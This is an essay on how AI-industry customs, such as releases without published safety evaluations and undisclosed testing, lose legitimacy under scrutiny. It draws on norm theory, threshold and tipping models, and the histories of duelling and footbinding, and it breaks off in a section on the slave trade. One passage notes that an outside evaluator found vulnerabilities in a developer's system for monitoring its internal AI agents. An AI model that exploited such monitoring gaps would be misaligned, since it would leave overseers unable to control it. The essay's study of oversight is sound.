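# How norms in AI development change under external and public scrutiny

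## What a norm in AI development is, and who examines it

Norms in AI development are the customs of the companies that build AI systems, such as what they test before releasing a model, what they publish about the tests, and whom they tell when they try something out. Lawmakers settled few of these matters in advance, and the companies settled the rest in practice by watching one another. Employees, outside researchers and the general public have since begun to examine some of these customs and object to them. As a result, a custom that nobody used to question can stop being accepted even while it remains legal.

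In everyday speech, people use "norm" and "standing" loosely, which causes trouble when they argue about whether a norm has changed. Social scientists and philosophers define both terms more precisely.

### What makes a custom a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), defines norms by two beliefs. People prefer to follow a norm only if they expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and think enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation).

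The book's first chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, gives the exact version. Take a rule R, a kind of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P meets these conditions:

- They know that R exists and that it applies in S.
- They prefer to conform to R in S, provided they believe (a) that a large enough part of P conforms and (b) that a large enough part of P expects them to conform.

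For some people (b) is too weak, because they conform only if they also believe that the others want them to and might punish them if they don't. The number of others that counts as "large enough" is a person's threshold, and it varies from person to person. S must be a mixed-motive situation, where interests conflict but everyone could still gain by cooperating.

Publishing safety results fits the pattern fairly well. It takes staff time, and the results may embarrass the company or help a competitor, so any one company might do better by withholding its results while the rest published theirs. Managers are following a norm if they publish because their competitors do and because they believe that competitors, researchers and customers think they should. Under the definition, a rule can also be a norm while nobody follows it, as long as people know the rule and would follow it if they thought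 the others would.

Habits, laws and moral convictions can all produce the same behaviour for different reasons. Brushing one's teeth is a habit because people do it whether or not they expect others to. Breaking a law carries formal penalties, whereas breaking a norm may lead to gossip, open censure, ostracism or no penalty at all. Law and custom can also conflict. Bicchieri describes a society in which bribing officials is illegal and many people privately condemn it, yet it is widespread and tolerated.

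That example also shows how norms differ from private moral beliefs, which need not depend on what other people do. *Social Norms* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011, revised 2023) distinguishes what a person thinks people ought to do from what she believes others think people ought to do, and reports that often only the second affects behaviour. An engineer may therefore believe that her company is releasing a model too early and still help release it. If many of her colleagues privately agree but each thinks no one else does, psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

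A company's rule becomes an industry norm only when other companies adopt it. In Stanford HAI's interview *Rob Reich* (2022), the political philosopher argues that corporate codes of conduct achieve little unless they spread, because the bad practice continues elsewhere. He also doubts that the field does much to punish misconduct informally. Scientists had ostracised a researcher who edited the genes of human embryos against an agreed moratorium, but almost nobody Reich knew could name an AI scientist who had lost their place in the profession because of their model.

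In an aside in *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri hypothesises that norms about private behaviour may outlast other norms because nobody directly observes whether people comply, but that they may decay very quickly once the extent of the deviance becomes public knowledge. If this holds for AI companies that work in private, a disclosure could shift a norm by correcting what people believed about each other, without changing anyone's moral views.

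### Legitimacy

Legitimacy is the shared judgement that a practice is proper, whether or not it is legal. The sociologist Mark Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, divides it into three forms. A practice has pragmatic legitimacy when it is useful to the people judging it, moral legitimacy when they think it is right, and cognitive legitimacy when it makes sense to them and they take it for granted. Cognitive legitimacy is easy to overlook because it consists largely in people not questioning the practice.

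Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, reviewed some 1,300 publications and conference papers on the subject, with Suchman as a co-author. They prefer to leave the word "desirable" out of his original definition, so as to keep legitimacy apart from reputation and status. People can dislike a company and still find its conduct proper. They also sort organisations into four states, which work just as well for practices:

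| State | What the people judging are doing |
|---|---|
| Accepted | They take it for granted and have not examined it lately |
| Proper | They have examined it and approved |
| Debated | They actively disagree about it |
| Illegitimate | They think it should change radically or stop |

On this account, "accepted" is a more secure position than "proper", because someone who has examined a norm once may examine it again. Debated cases tend to be unstable and to drift towards legitimacy or illegitimacy. Siraz et al. (2022), in *Theorizing the Grey Area between Legitimacy and Illegitimacy*, point out that scholars have mostly treated legitimacy as either-or, and they instead study the cases in between.

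An invented case shows how a practice can move through these states without any change in the law. Suppose five companies sell a homework assistant to schools. Before each update, each company moves one pupil in fifty to the new version for two weeks, without telling the pupil or the school, and compares the marks. No statute forbids this, and nobody has thought about it. Then a teacher notices that two pupils at the same desk are getting different explanations of fractions, one of them wrong, and asks why. The company answers, accurately, that everyone in the business tests this way. A newspaper prints the answer, and parents who had never heard of the trials write to the school.

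A year later, all five companies still run the trials, and no legislature has addressed them. But schools now ask for a clause about trials in their contracts, and a few engineers at one company have asked for other work. The trials are as legal and as useful to the companies as before, but people now debate a practice they used to accept. In Bicchieri's terms, the empirical expectation has survived (everyone still does it), while the normative expectation has weakened, because the staff can no longer assume that other people approve.

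Public debate over a company's legitimacy hurts it even if no law follows. Deephouse and colleagues find that legitimate organisations can largely go about their business unquestioned, while debated ones face close monitoring and lose customers and partners who would rather not be involved.

### Two practices, and the documents around them

Two practices make good test cases for AI. One is release without a published safety evaluation, where a company doesn't disclose what its safety tests found or whether it ran any. The other is undisclosed testing, where a company tries a model on people, outside systems or public rankings without telling those affected or the public. Medicine has much stricter rules for equivalent conduct. Someone who invents a drug in a garage cannot try it on the neighbours without a regulator's approval, as Reich told Stanford HAI, whereas in 2022 the owner of an AI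 model could deploy it more or less at will.

Nobody censures a company for publishing its results or telling people about a trial. These practices are customs that others tolerate, not quite norms in Bicchieri's sense, though a norm against them may form. Inside a company, however, everyone may expect everyone else to respect a release date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a deployment on schedule.

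Critics sometimes call a release without a published evaluation an "unsafe release". Developers often dispute that label, and a missing document is weak evidence that safeguards are missing. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child abuse imagery, audited the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators. Several, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no public model card, but the paper warns that this does not show they lacked safety measures.

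There is also no agreed line between safe and unsafe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how developers could apply their criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. Two companies could therefore read the same test results and reach opposite decisions in good faith. "Release without a published safety evaluation" is a clumsier description than "unsafe", but an outsider can check whether it is true.

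The missing document in such cases is usually the system card, also called a model card, which a developer publishes with a model to report the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. The developer writes the card and decides what goes in it, although many cards also cite outside benchmarks and findings. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information of this sort rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or lets a reader find out whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

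A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes all three as setting capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. Publishing a framework began as a voluntary custom. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable models, calls it an "industry best practice" (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026), but finds the reporting uneven and concludes that it should be mandatory.

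Both kinds of document leave out internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. A card published with a release contains no information about a model still used only in-house. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define internal deployment differently. They count any model that does privileged work for its developer, such as AI research, safety evaluation or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. They argue that a definition limited to unreleased models would miss many that do safety-critical work.

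SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send quarterly summaries to the state. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a description of how the developer uses the model. Charnock and colleagues note that neither text specifies what information about internal deployments a company should disclose or make public.

### Three kinds of examiner

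Insiders are current and former employees of an AI company. They alone can see the test results before anyone edits them, the argument about the release date, and how far daily conduct has drifted from the written policy. An insider can object in a meeting, refuse a task, resign, or go to a regulator or a journalist.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes the first-hand accounts of safety and governance researchers who left leading AI companies between 2024 and 2026, among them Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, as an unusually public record. Several of those accounts describe standards that eroded over successive deployments in which nothing visibly went wrong. The accounts come from people unhappy enough to leave, and the paper says they need systematic analysis before anyone treats the pattern as established. Those who stay have a different weakness,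 because close-knit teams are prone to groupthink, in which members keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away.

External scrutiny comes from people outside the company with relevant expertise or authority, such as evaluators, academics, journalists and regulators. Most of them see little more than any customer does. Brundage and colleagues report that third-party assessments rely mostly on public information and publicly available products. Outsiders who get deeper access usually get it through one-off contracts whose terms few people see, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

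Deeper access has helped outside evaluators find flaws. The British and American government institutes that test models before release have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

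How much an outsider can vouch for depends on that access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from audits that rely heavily on what the company provides to audits that could rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice on the lowest level and consider the upper two not yet feasible. Some of them work for METR and similar organisations, so they have an interest in more auditing, though the limits they describe also apply to their own work.

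Outside experts can publish what they find, and they can compare companies, which an employee of one company is badly placed to do. Regulators can also compel companies to act, within the powers a legislature has given them. Other outsiders have a slower influence. Early customs about access and disclosure act as a kind of "soft law", as Brundage and colleagues call it, and help determine what later, formal oversight can realistically demand.

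Public scrutiny is the attention and judgement of users, voters and people in general. They see the product, the company's published documents and the news. A system card is hard to understand without training, and a well-run undisclosed test is designed so that the public won't notice it, so the public mostly depends on an insider or an expert for the facts.

The public can put considerable pressure on developers. Customers can leave, and voters can press for a law. Deephouse and colleagues observe that a single social-media post can start a challenge to even a well-established organisation, and that the press shapes public opinion as well as reflecting it. Governments are also customers. When British Columbia began to grant timber access only to contractors with acceptable safety standards, firms that fell short could not work there. The public has the least power over internal deployment,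 since there is no product to try and no purchase to withhold.

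## Why doubted practices persist, and what tips them

A practice can carry on long after most of the people who keep it going have lost faith in it. Often they don't know how many others have lost faith too. Even when they do know, the first to act differently may have too much to lose. Telling people what their colleagues think solves the first problem but does much less to protect whoever goes first.

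### Hidden doubts

Pluralistic ignorance often begins with people keeping quiet about their doubts. The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for hiding one's real view to avoid the consequences of stating it. Suppose an engineer thinks a model isn't ready for release but says in a meeting that it looks fine, because she doesn't want to be the one who holds up the launch. Her colleagues assume she is in favour. If several of them are doing the same, everyone leaves the meeting with a false idea of what the others think and more reason to keep quiet next time.

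*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) lists historical cases of people misjudging others' views. Kuran argued that many people in the late Soviet period opposed the regime but believed others supported it. In 1968, most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation.

Preference falsification can also occur without pluralistic ignorance. People living under a dictator may know that their neighbours are only pretending to support him, and still pretend themselves because they fear the police. Since they already know what their neighbours think, being told wouldn't help them.

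Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether it helps to correct people's mistaken beliefs about what others think. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. Each session brought together 30 men from the same area, and the average participant knew 15 of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then offered the men a reward for correctly guessing how many others in their session had agreed. About three-quarters guessed too low.

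A random half of the men then learned the true number. Afterwards each man chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. About 32% of the men who had learned the number chose the app, compared with 23% of those who hadn't. The whole increase came from men who had guessed too low. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives. These figures are based on what participants reported, and the study was too small to show whether more of the women ended up in work.

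In a separate experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either from home or, for 20% more pay, interviewing people in shopping malls. It told some of them, chosen at random, that 82% of young married men in a national survey approved of women working outside the home. About 33% of the women who were told this chose the malls, compared with 18% of the others.

Hearing the number may have changed some men's own opinions as well as their beliefs about other people's. Bursztyn and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't ask for the men's opinions again, though most of the men had approved from the start. The finding may also be specific to the question asked. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University, largely reproduced the underestimation but found a markedly different pattern on questions about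 how women's work affects the family.

In another of Bursztyn and colleagues' surveys, men who often discussed the subject with male friends and relatives misjudged other men's views only slightly, while men who rarely discussed it misjudged them badly. An AI company where staff argue openly about release dates might therefore have much less hidden doubt than one where the subject is awkward.

The Saudi figures can't show whether AI researchers misjudge their colleagues' views on risk. To find out, someone would have to survey researchers on what they think of a practice and what share of their colleagues they expect to agree, then compare the answers. Asking only for their own views could show that doubts are common, but not that they are hidden. If most staff turned out to approve of the practice, publishing the result would probably strengthen it.

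### Thresholds

Even when people can see what others are doing, whether a doubted practice persists depends on how many others each person needs to see abandon it first. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), models choices between two options whose costs and benefits depend on how many others have chosen each. A person's threshold is the number of others she must see act before the benefits of acting exceed the costs for her. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for going on strike than teachers with it, because being one of a few strikers is riskier for them.

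A person's threshold, meaning how many others must act before they join in, doesn't show whether they think the act is right. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't think it right to break the law or even particularly want to. None could admit this without losing status, so they joined in once others had.

Let r be the number of people acting at some moment, and let F(r) be the number of people whose threshold is at or below r. Everyone counted in F(r) now has enough company, so a moment later F(r) people will be acting. The process stops when this changes nothing, that is, when

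r = F(r).

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and the riot grows by one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

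Suppose the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2. F(0) is still 1, so one person still breaks the window. But F(1) is now also 1, because nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker watched by solid citizens, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

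One more person breaking a window, for some reason of their own, would have started a riot in the second crowd too. With two people acting, both of those with threshold 2 would have joined, and everyone else would have followed. So r = 1 and r = 100 both solve the equation. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Thomas Schelling's treatment from about the same time stressed that a group can have several such resting points, whereas Granovetter started from nobody acting and asked where the group would first come to rest. In a company, a resignation or a journalist's question might play the part of the extra person and start a norm cascade, the rapid adoption of a new norm in which each adopter makes the next more likely.

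The average view in a group is therefore a poor guide to what the group will do. Granovetter modeled a riot among 100 people whose thresholds for joining followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the spread. When the standard deviation was below about 12.2, the riot stopped at around six people or fewer. Just above that, nearly everyone joined. He could explain this mathematically but found no obvious sociological explanation.

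Chance also matters. Suppose that each threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common in a city's population, and that crowds of 100 form at random. In 37% of crowds, nobody is willing to start, and in another 14%, one person starts but nobody is willing to be second. Just over half of the crowds therefore produce no more than one rioter, even though all the crowds come from the same population. By the same reasoning, two AI companies whose staff hold the same range of views could react differently to the same release.

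These results make the model hard to use for prediction. Nobody can observe a person's threshold directly before they act, and inferring thresholds from the order in which people acted is nearly circular. Granovetter reports that David Dozier tried to get around this problem with data on when women in 23 Korean villages took up family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how thresholds depended on the women's circumstances, then predicted what happened in the other five. The threshold model beat ordinary methods when those circumstances explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and did worse when they explained less. Some of the facts Dozier used could not have been known in advance, so this was not quite a fair test.

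### How much people can see

Granovetter's basic model assumes that everyone can see what everyone else is doing. But he recognised that people sometimes hide what they have done because they fear being known as one of the few who did it. Enough people may then have acted to prompt many more to join them, but the others don't know this and so don't act. He called this pluralistic ignorance too.

In this example with invented numbers, 100 engineers at an AI company are each deciding whether to object to a release without a published safety evaluation. Ten will object whatever anyone else does. The other 90 will object only if enough colleagues do so first. One of them needs 1 colleague to have objected, another needs 2, and so on up to 90.

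If everyone can see every objection, the first ten objectors prompt the engineers with thresholds of 1 to 10 to object, which makes 20 objectors. Those 20 prompt the engineers with thresholds of 11 to 20, which makes 30, and so on until all 100 have objected.

Suppose instead that each engineer sees only half of the objectors, rounded down, perhaps because the rest complained privately to a manager. With ten objectors, each engineer sees five, so only the engineers with thresholds 1 to 5 join, bringing the total to 15. Engineers then see seven objectors, and the total rises to 17. Next they see eight, and it rises to 18, then nine, and it rises to 19. With 19 objectors they still see only nine, so nobody else joins.

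| Round | Objecting, if all are visible | Objecting, if half are visible | Number each engineer then sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 7 |
| 2 | 30 | 17 | 8 |
| 3 | 40 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 50 | 19 | 9 |
| 9 | 100 | 19 | 9 |

The engineers have the same opinions and courage in both cases. More generally, if people can see a share s of those acting, the process in this example stops at about 10/(1 − s) people. It stops at roughly 40 if they can see three-quarters of those acting, and they would need to see about nine-tenths for it to get near 100. An open letter from employees can raise that share, because anyone can count the signatures.

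The illustration assumes that people take the number of objections they see as the total. An engineer who knew that half the objections were private could double the number she saw, and if everyone did that, the process would reach 100 again.

Who has visibly joined also matters. Granovetter considers a person with a threshold of 50% in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 have joined. If all 100 were strangers to her, she would stay out. But suppose she knows 20 of them, 15 of whom have joined, and a friend influences her twice as much as a stranger. The weighted count is then 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so she joins.

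### Experiments on tipping

The threshold model shows that small differences could decide whether a norm survives. Researchers have since tested whether this happens with real people by creating small societies in the laboratory and online.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them among ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round they paired the members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both partners typed a name for it at the same time, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own choices and their partners', and didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates, who always entered the same alternative name.

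In groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, an average of only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name by the end. Where confederates made up 25% or more, between 72% and 100% of the ordinary participants adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group. In one matched pair of groups, the successful minority had just one more confederate than the one that failed.

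Centola and colleagues say they don't expect the 25% figure to be universal, though people often quote it as if it were. In their model, the figure rises with the number of past encounters people take into account, but it stays well below half. Earlier estimates ran from 10% to 40%. The experiment also had only ten groups, and participants had no stake in which name won as long as they matched their partners. Bicchieri's definition of a social norm requires that people's interests partly conflict, so strictly speaking the experiment tested conventions, not social norms.

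*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) describes an experiment that gave people a reason to want change but made it expensive to go first. The 1,020 participants were divided into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In every round, each member met a random partner and chose blue or green. At the start everyone earned more by choosing blue, so blue became the norm. Then members' rewards switched at random, one person after another, until everyone would have done better if the group had moved to green. But partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, and each member's penalty grew with the number of people in the group choosing the other colour, so whoever moved to green first paid the most.

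The researchers told everyone how the rewards would change and how quickly, which ruled out pluralistic ignorance. Their version of the threshold model puts the tipping point at

f = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p,

where f is the share of the group that must have left the old norm before it pays to follow, even for someone who doesn't expect her own choice to speed up the change. The benefit of choosing the colour she now prefers is b, and p is the largest penalty for being out of step. People who think their choice will speed things up have lower thresholds, and a few will go first.

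In the baseline version, the benefit was small compared with the penalty, and f was 43%. A larger benefit lowered f to 30% in a second version, and a smaller penalty lowered it to 23% in a third. The model predicted that groups would abandon blue if f was below about 35% and would otherwise keep it. By the formula, f is below that threshold when the benefit is at least 30% of the maximum penalty. Across all the versions, the model's predictions were right for 96% of the groups.

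In one version the members set the penalty themselves, and they set it too high, which preserved a norm that was costing them money. Those who started a change tended to tolerate risk more and dislike conformity more than the others. This fits the worry that employees who speak out may be untypical of their colleagues, though being untypical doesn't make them wrong.

Andreoni and colleagues make a strong case that cost alone can keep a group from changing, even when everybody knows that the others want to change. Their success rate is weaker evidence about forecasting outside the laboratory, because they chose b and p themselves and told the participants. Nobody knows either figure for an AI company, and the people involved would probably disagree about them.

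### A shift in open-source code

Programmers who use AI to write code have had no settled rule about whether to disclose it. Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, studied 14,300 commits (saved changes to a project's code) from 7,393 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub from 2023 to 2025. Almost none of the commits explicitly credited an AI tool in early 2024, and only 6% did in July 2025. The share then jumped to 59% in September before falling to about 40% by November. Kraishan thinks the pattern looks like a tipping point.

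Another possible explanation is that programmers changed tools. Commits that mentioned Claude, Anthropic's assistant, explicitly credited it at a high rate throughout, between 60% and 77%. For GitHub Copilot, the rate rose only from 0% to about 7%. A shift from Copilot to Claude would raise the overall rate even if no user of either tool changed their habits. For example, a sample split evenly between Claude commits at 70% and Copilot commits at 7% would have an overall rate of about 39%. Kraishan names growing use of Claude as one likely cause. If a tool adds the credit line automatically, the programmer may not have chosen to include it.

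The sample has problems too. Kraishan found the commits by searching for the names of AI tools and phrases such as "ai generated", so the sample mostly misses programmers who used AI without saying so. The paper describes a sample limited to projects created before 2023 with at least 100 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity). But its own figures show that about 93% of the commits came from projects with fewer than 100 stars, and most came from projects created in 2023 or later.

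Disclosure became more common in this sample, but the study can't show that one programmer's disclosure made others more likely to disclose. Disclosing seems to have done programmers little harm. Code that openly credited AI drew somewhat more questions and comments, but their tone stayed close to neutral. Commit messages in public projects are open to all, so programmers could easily see whether others were disclosing.

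### From laboratory groups to AI companies

The threshold model seems to fit an AI company reasonably well. It has many employees, who differ in how much they can risk losing and may be hiding some of their doubts. But the stakes are much higher than in the laboratory. A participant who typed the wrong name lost part of a study payment, whereas an engineer who objects to a release may risk her job.

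In Andreoni and colleagues' formula, a higher penalty for dissent raises the tipping point, but never above half of the group as long as change brings some benefit. This limit depends on each dissenter's penalty shrinking as more people dissent. If managers kept punishing dissent no matter how many people joined in, the tipping point might be higher than half, or might not exist.

The model fits the dealings between companies less well. In a market of five companies, 25% is barely more than one company, and which company moves matters more than how many do. Baronchelli (2024), one of the researchers behind the face-naming experiment, notes in *Shaping new norms for AI* that the cost of energy and the shortage of talent have concentrated the most advanced research in a few private companies. He suggests that students who want better rules at their universities and non-native English speakers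 who want to use AI as an editor might form a critical mass over AI, but he doesn't suggest developers.

Rivalry is a more serious difficulty. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that moving first is often a disadvantage, even when people share reasons to change. In the two tipping experiments, people who held out after most of the group had switched lost money, but an AI company that holds out might make money, and may gain more as its rivals hold back more. If four companies delay their releases until they have published their safety results, for example, the fifth can release early and take some of their customers.

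Granovetter's simple model assumes that once enough people have joined to make joining worthwhile, it stays worthwhile however many more join. But he allowed for exceptions, such as a diner in a strange town who avoids restaurants that are nearly empty or too crowded. With enough people like that, a group's behavior may never settle. Similarly, a company might adopt a safety practice once half of its rivals had done so, then drop it when nearly all of them had adopted it, because that is when dropping it would be most profitable.

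Tipping is still possible among companies. If customers or governments began to penalise the last company to change, the situation would be more like the one in the laboratory. A joint pledge can also make going first less of a disadvantage, as Chinese families found when they promised together to give up footbinding.

Rivals who make a pledge to each other can still quit it later. Baronchelli gives the example of Twitter, whose departure from the European Union's voluntary code on misinformation became public in May 2023. In his view, the code stayed voluntary to avoid scaring off the dominant companies, at the risk that they would follow it only while it suited them.

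## Customs that lost their honour: duelling, footbinding and the slave trade

Duelling, footbinding and the slave trade lasted for centuries, and people depended on them for their rank, their marriages or their fortunes. All three ended long after the arguments against them had become familiar. Philosophers and historians disagree about what ended them, and no single explanation fits all three cases equally well.

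### Duelling

In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then Britain's prime minister, fought a duel with the Earl of Winchilsea. Duelling was illegal, the church had long condemned it, and Enlightenment philosophers thought it irrational. Less than three decades later, according to The Independent's review of *The Honour Code*, nobody, let alone a prime minister, could have expected to fight a duel without censure.

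In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah studied the end of duelling, footbinding and the Atlantic slave trade. He found that in each case people had known good arguments against the practice well before they gave it up. Barnes & Noble's review of the book quotes his conclusion that it wasn't "that people were bowled over by new moral arguments".

Appiah's explanation is honour, roughly the respect people earn by living up to a shared code. Even a gentleman who knew that duels were wrong lost the respect of other gentlemen if he refused a challenge. In The Philosophers' Magazine's *In Defence of Honour*, Appiah describes honour as a system of demands separate from morality, which people can feel even when the two conflict. A practice ends when it stops bringing honour and people begin to feel disgraced by it. As the philosopher Simon Blackburn puts it in his review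 of *The Honor Code*, reformers therefore had to stir up contempt and shame, including the shame of belonging to a society that allowed such things.

This account explains why gentlemen kept duelling after the state banned it, but it does less to explain why honour changed when it did. Seventeenth-century kings had already tried to stamp out duelling, partly to control their nobles. New Humanist describes the later attack on duelling as part of a wider assault on the aristocracy and its traditions. If so, duelling may have become shameful because the people who practised it were losing power. Appiah's account is compatible with this, since, according to Kirkus Reviews' summary of *The Honor Code*, he links duelling to a time when aristocrats were the only people who mattered in Britain.

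The political theorist Sharon Krause (2011), in a review of *The Honor Code*, objects that Appiah's historical cases are mostly about reputation. She argues that honour also includes self-respect, which comes from keeping to a code of principles. Someone who cares only about reputation can carry on a practice in secret, but self-respect gives a person a reason to stop even when nobody is watching. Krause finds this fuller kind of honour in two modern people Appiah describes, including Ian Fishback, an American army captain who reported human rights abuses by his own side.

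### Footbinding

Chinese families began to bind a girl's feet when she was about six to eight years old. They bent the four smaller toes under the foot and kept it tightly bandaged day and night, until it was about four inches long. The first years were extremely painful, and perhaps one girl in ten died. In 1835, between 50% and 80% of Chinese women had bound feet, depending on the area. Families gave many reasons for the custom, but the immediate one was always that a daughter needed bound feet to marry well.

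Appiah relies mainly on Kang Youwei, a reformer who told the emperor that nothing made the Chinese such objects of ridicule as footbinding. Ridicule may explain why educated people wanted the custom to end, but it doesn't explain how families were able to stop. If a mother left her daughter's feet unbound while everyone else continued the practice, her daughter might not find a husband.

The political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, tries to explain this by treating footbinding as a convention, a practice that each family keeps up because the others do, even if all of them would be better off without it. He sees infibulation, a severe form of female genital cutting, the same way. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, 60% of the women and 58% of the men wanted genital cutting abolished, but 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned to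 have it done to their own daughters.

An example with invented numbers shows how families could escape footbinding. Suppose a family with a daughter shares a marriage market with 100 other families. The table gives the value of each choice to that family, in points.

| Other families choosing natural feet | Value of binding | Value of natural feet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −15 |
| 30 | 6 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 |
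| 100 | 20 | 35 |

Natural feet become more valuable as more families accept them, because a daughter with natural feet has more possible husbands. Binding also becomes more valuable, because fewer rivals have the small feet that some families still want. When everyone binds, a family that stops alone sees its payoff fall from 0 to −15. If about 30 families stop together, a number Mackie calls k, they are no worse off than before, and a larger group is better off. At 50, the tipping point t, the two choices are equally good.

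Members of the anti-footbinding societies promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise provided husbands for the daughters whose feet were left unbound.

In the example, a family in a group of 30 would still gain 6 points by going back to binding, although Mackie writes that the temptation to break the pledge disappears once the group reaches k. Families therefore need some other reason to keep the pledge until the group passes t. The pledge was public, and breaking it damaged a family's honour, which may have been reason enough.

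The societies also told people about the harm footbinding did and pointed out that no other country practised it. Suppose this takes 4 points off the value of binding and adds 5 to the value of natural feet. The tipping point falls from 50 families to 20, and since 30 have already pledged, everyone else follows. Shame could also work by making binding less attractive, so Appiah and Mackie may be describing two parts of one process. Before the tipping point, though, a campaign can change many minds without changing what anyone does. Mackie therefore advises reformers to judge their progress by attitudes instead of behaviour.

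The timing fits this account fairly well. China's Manchu rulers tried and failed to abolish footbinding in 1665, despite intimidating penalties. Another edict failed in 1847, and condemnation by influential scholars through the nineteenth century had no visible effect. Missionaries founded the first pledge society in 1874, borrowing the idea from Americans who pledged to give up alcohol. A national society followed in 1895. Another, founded by Chinese reformers in 1897, eventually had 300,000 members.

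In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of females with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures presumably describe girls reaching the age for binding, since older women's feet would not have recovered in 20 years. A new government banned footbinding in 1912, and this time the ban worked in many places. Leading Chinese opinion had already turned against the practice by 1908, so families had less to lose by obeying.

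Mackie argues against the view that modernisation would have ended footbinding in China anyway, because the dates don't fit. Footbinding in the cities ended between about 1895 and 1912, but family life changed later and more slowly. Parents still arranged about a fifth of urban marriages in the early 1950s. A missionary also reported in 1865 that only poverty kept the custom from spreading to all women, which suggests that growing wealth alone would have led to more footbinding.

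The anthropologist Hill Gates doubted that anti-footbinding societies had much to do with the custom's end, except perhaps in cities or among the elite, because the people she surveyed almost never remembered hearing any propaganda against it. Footbinding was more common where girls did work they could do sitting down, such as making cloth at home. Gates argued that it declined as cheap factory goods replaced what they made.

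Mackie answers that the societies could have influenced villagers indirectly, through the example of the elite, and that families had always weighed marriage against the need for labour. The first claim is plausible but hard to check. Gates better explains where footbinding was common. Mackie's convention theory more easily explains why it vanished so fast and never came back. Gates herself thought this disappearance peculiar compared with other customs about women.

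Some later evidence for pledges comes from Senegal. In 1998 Mackie learned that villagers there had come up with a pledge against genital cutting without having heard of his article. The pledge had succeeded in Malicounda, and nearby villages were making their own. Mackie was reporting on his own theory, but he had predicted the result. He also expected pledges to matter more for genital cutting than for footbinding, because it is harder to see which families have stopped cutting.

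### How the slave trade became somebody's fault

In *Moral Capital*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown asks why a movement against the slave trade formed in Britain in the late 1780s and not earlier. The belief that slavery was wrong was much older, since late Roman legal writers had already described it as contrary to nature. Brown thinks people rarely act on their moral beliefs, and he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he eats a lot of meat despite knowing the ethical case against it. He therefore thinks a historian has to explain why people sometimes do act on their beliefs.

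Brown's explanation begins with American colonists objecting to new tax laws from London. They first appealed to their rights as British subjects, but this didn't get them far because Parliament was sovereign under the British constitution. So they appealed to natural rights, which everyone was supposed to have. Quakers in Pennsylvania had been turning against slaveholding among themselves, and one of them, Anthony Benezet, asked in print why enslaved people did not have natural rights too.

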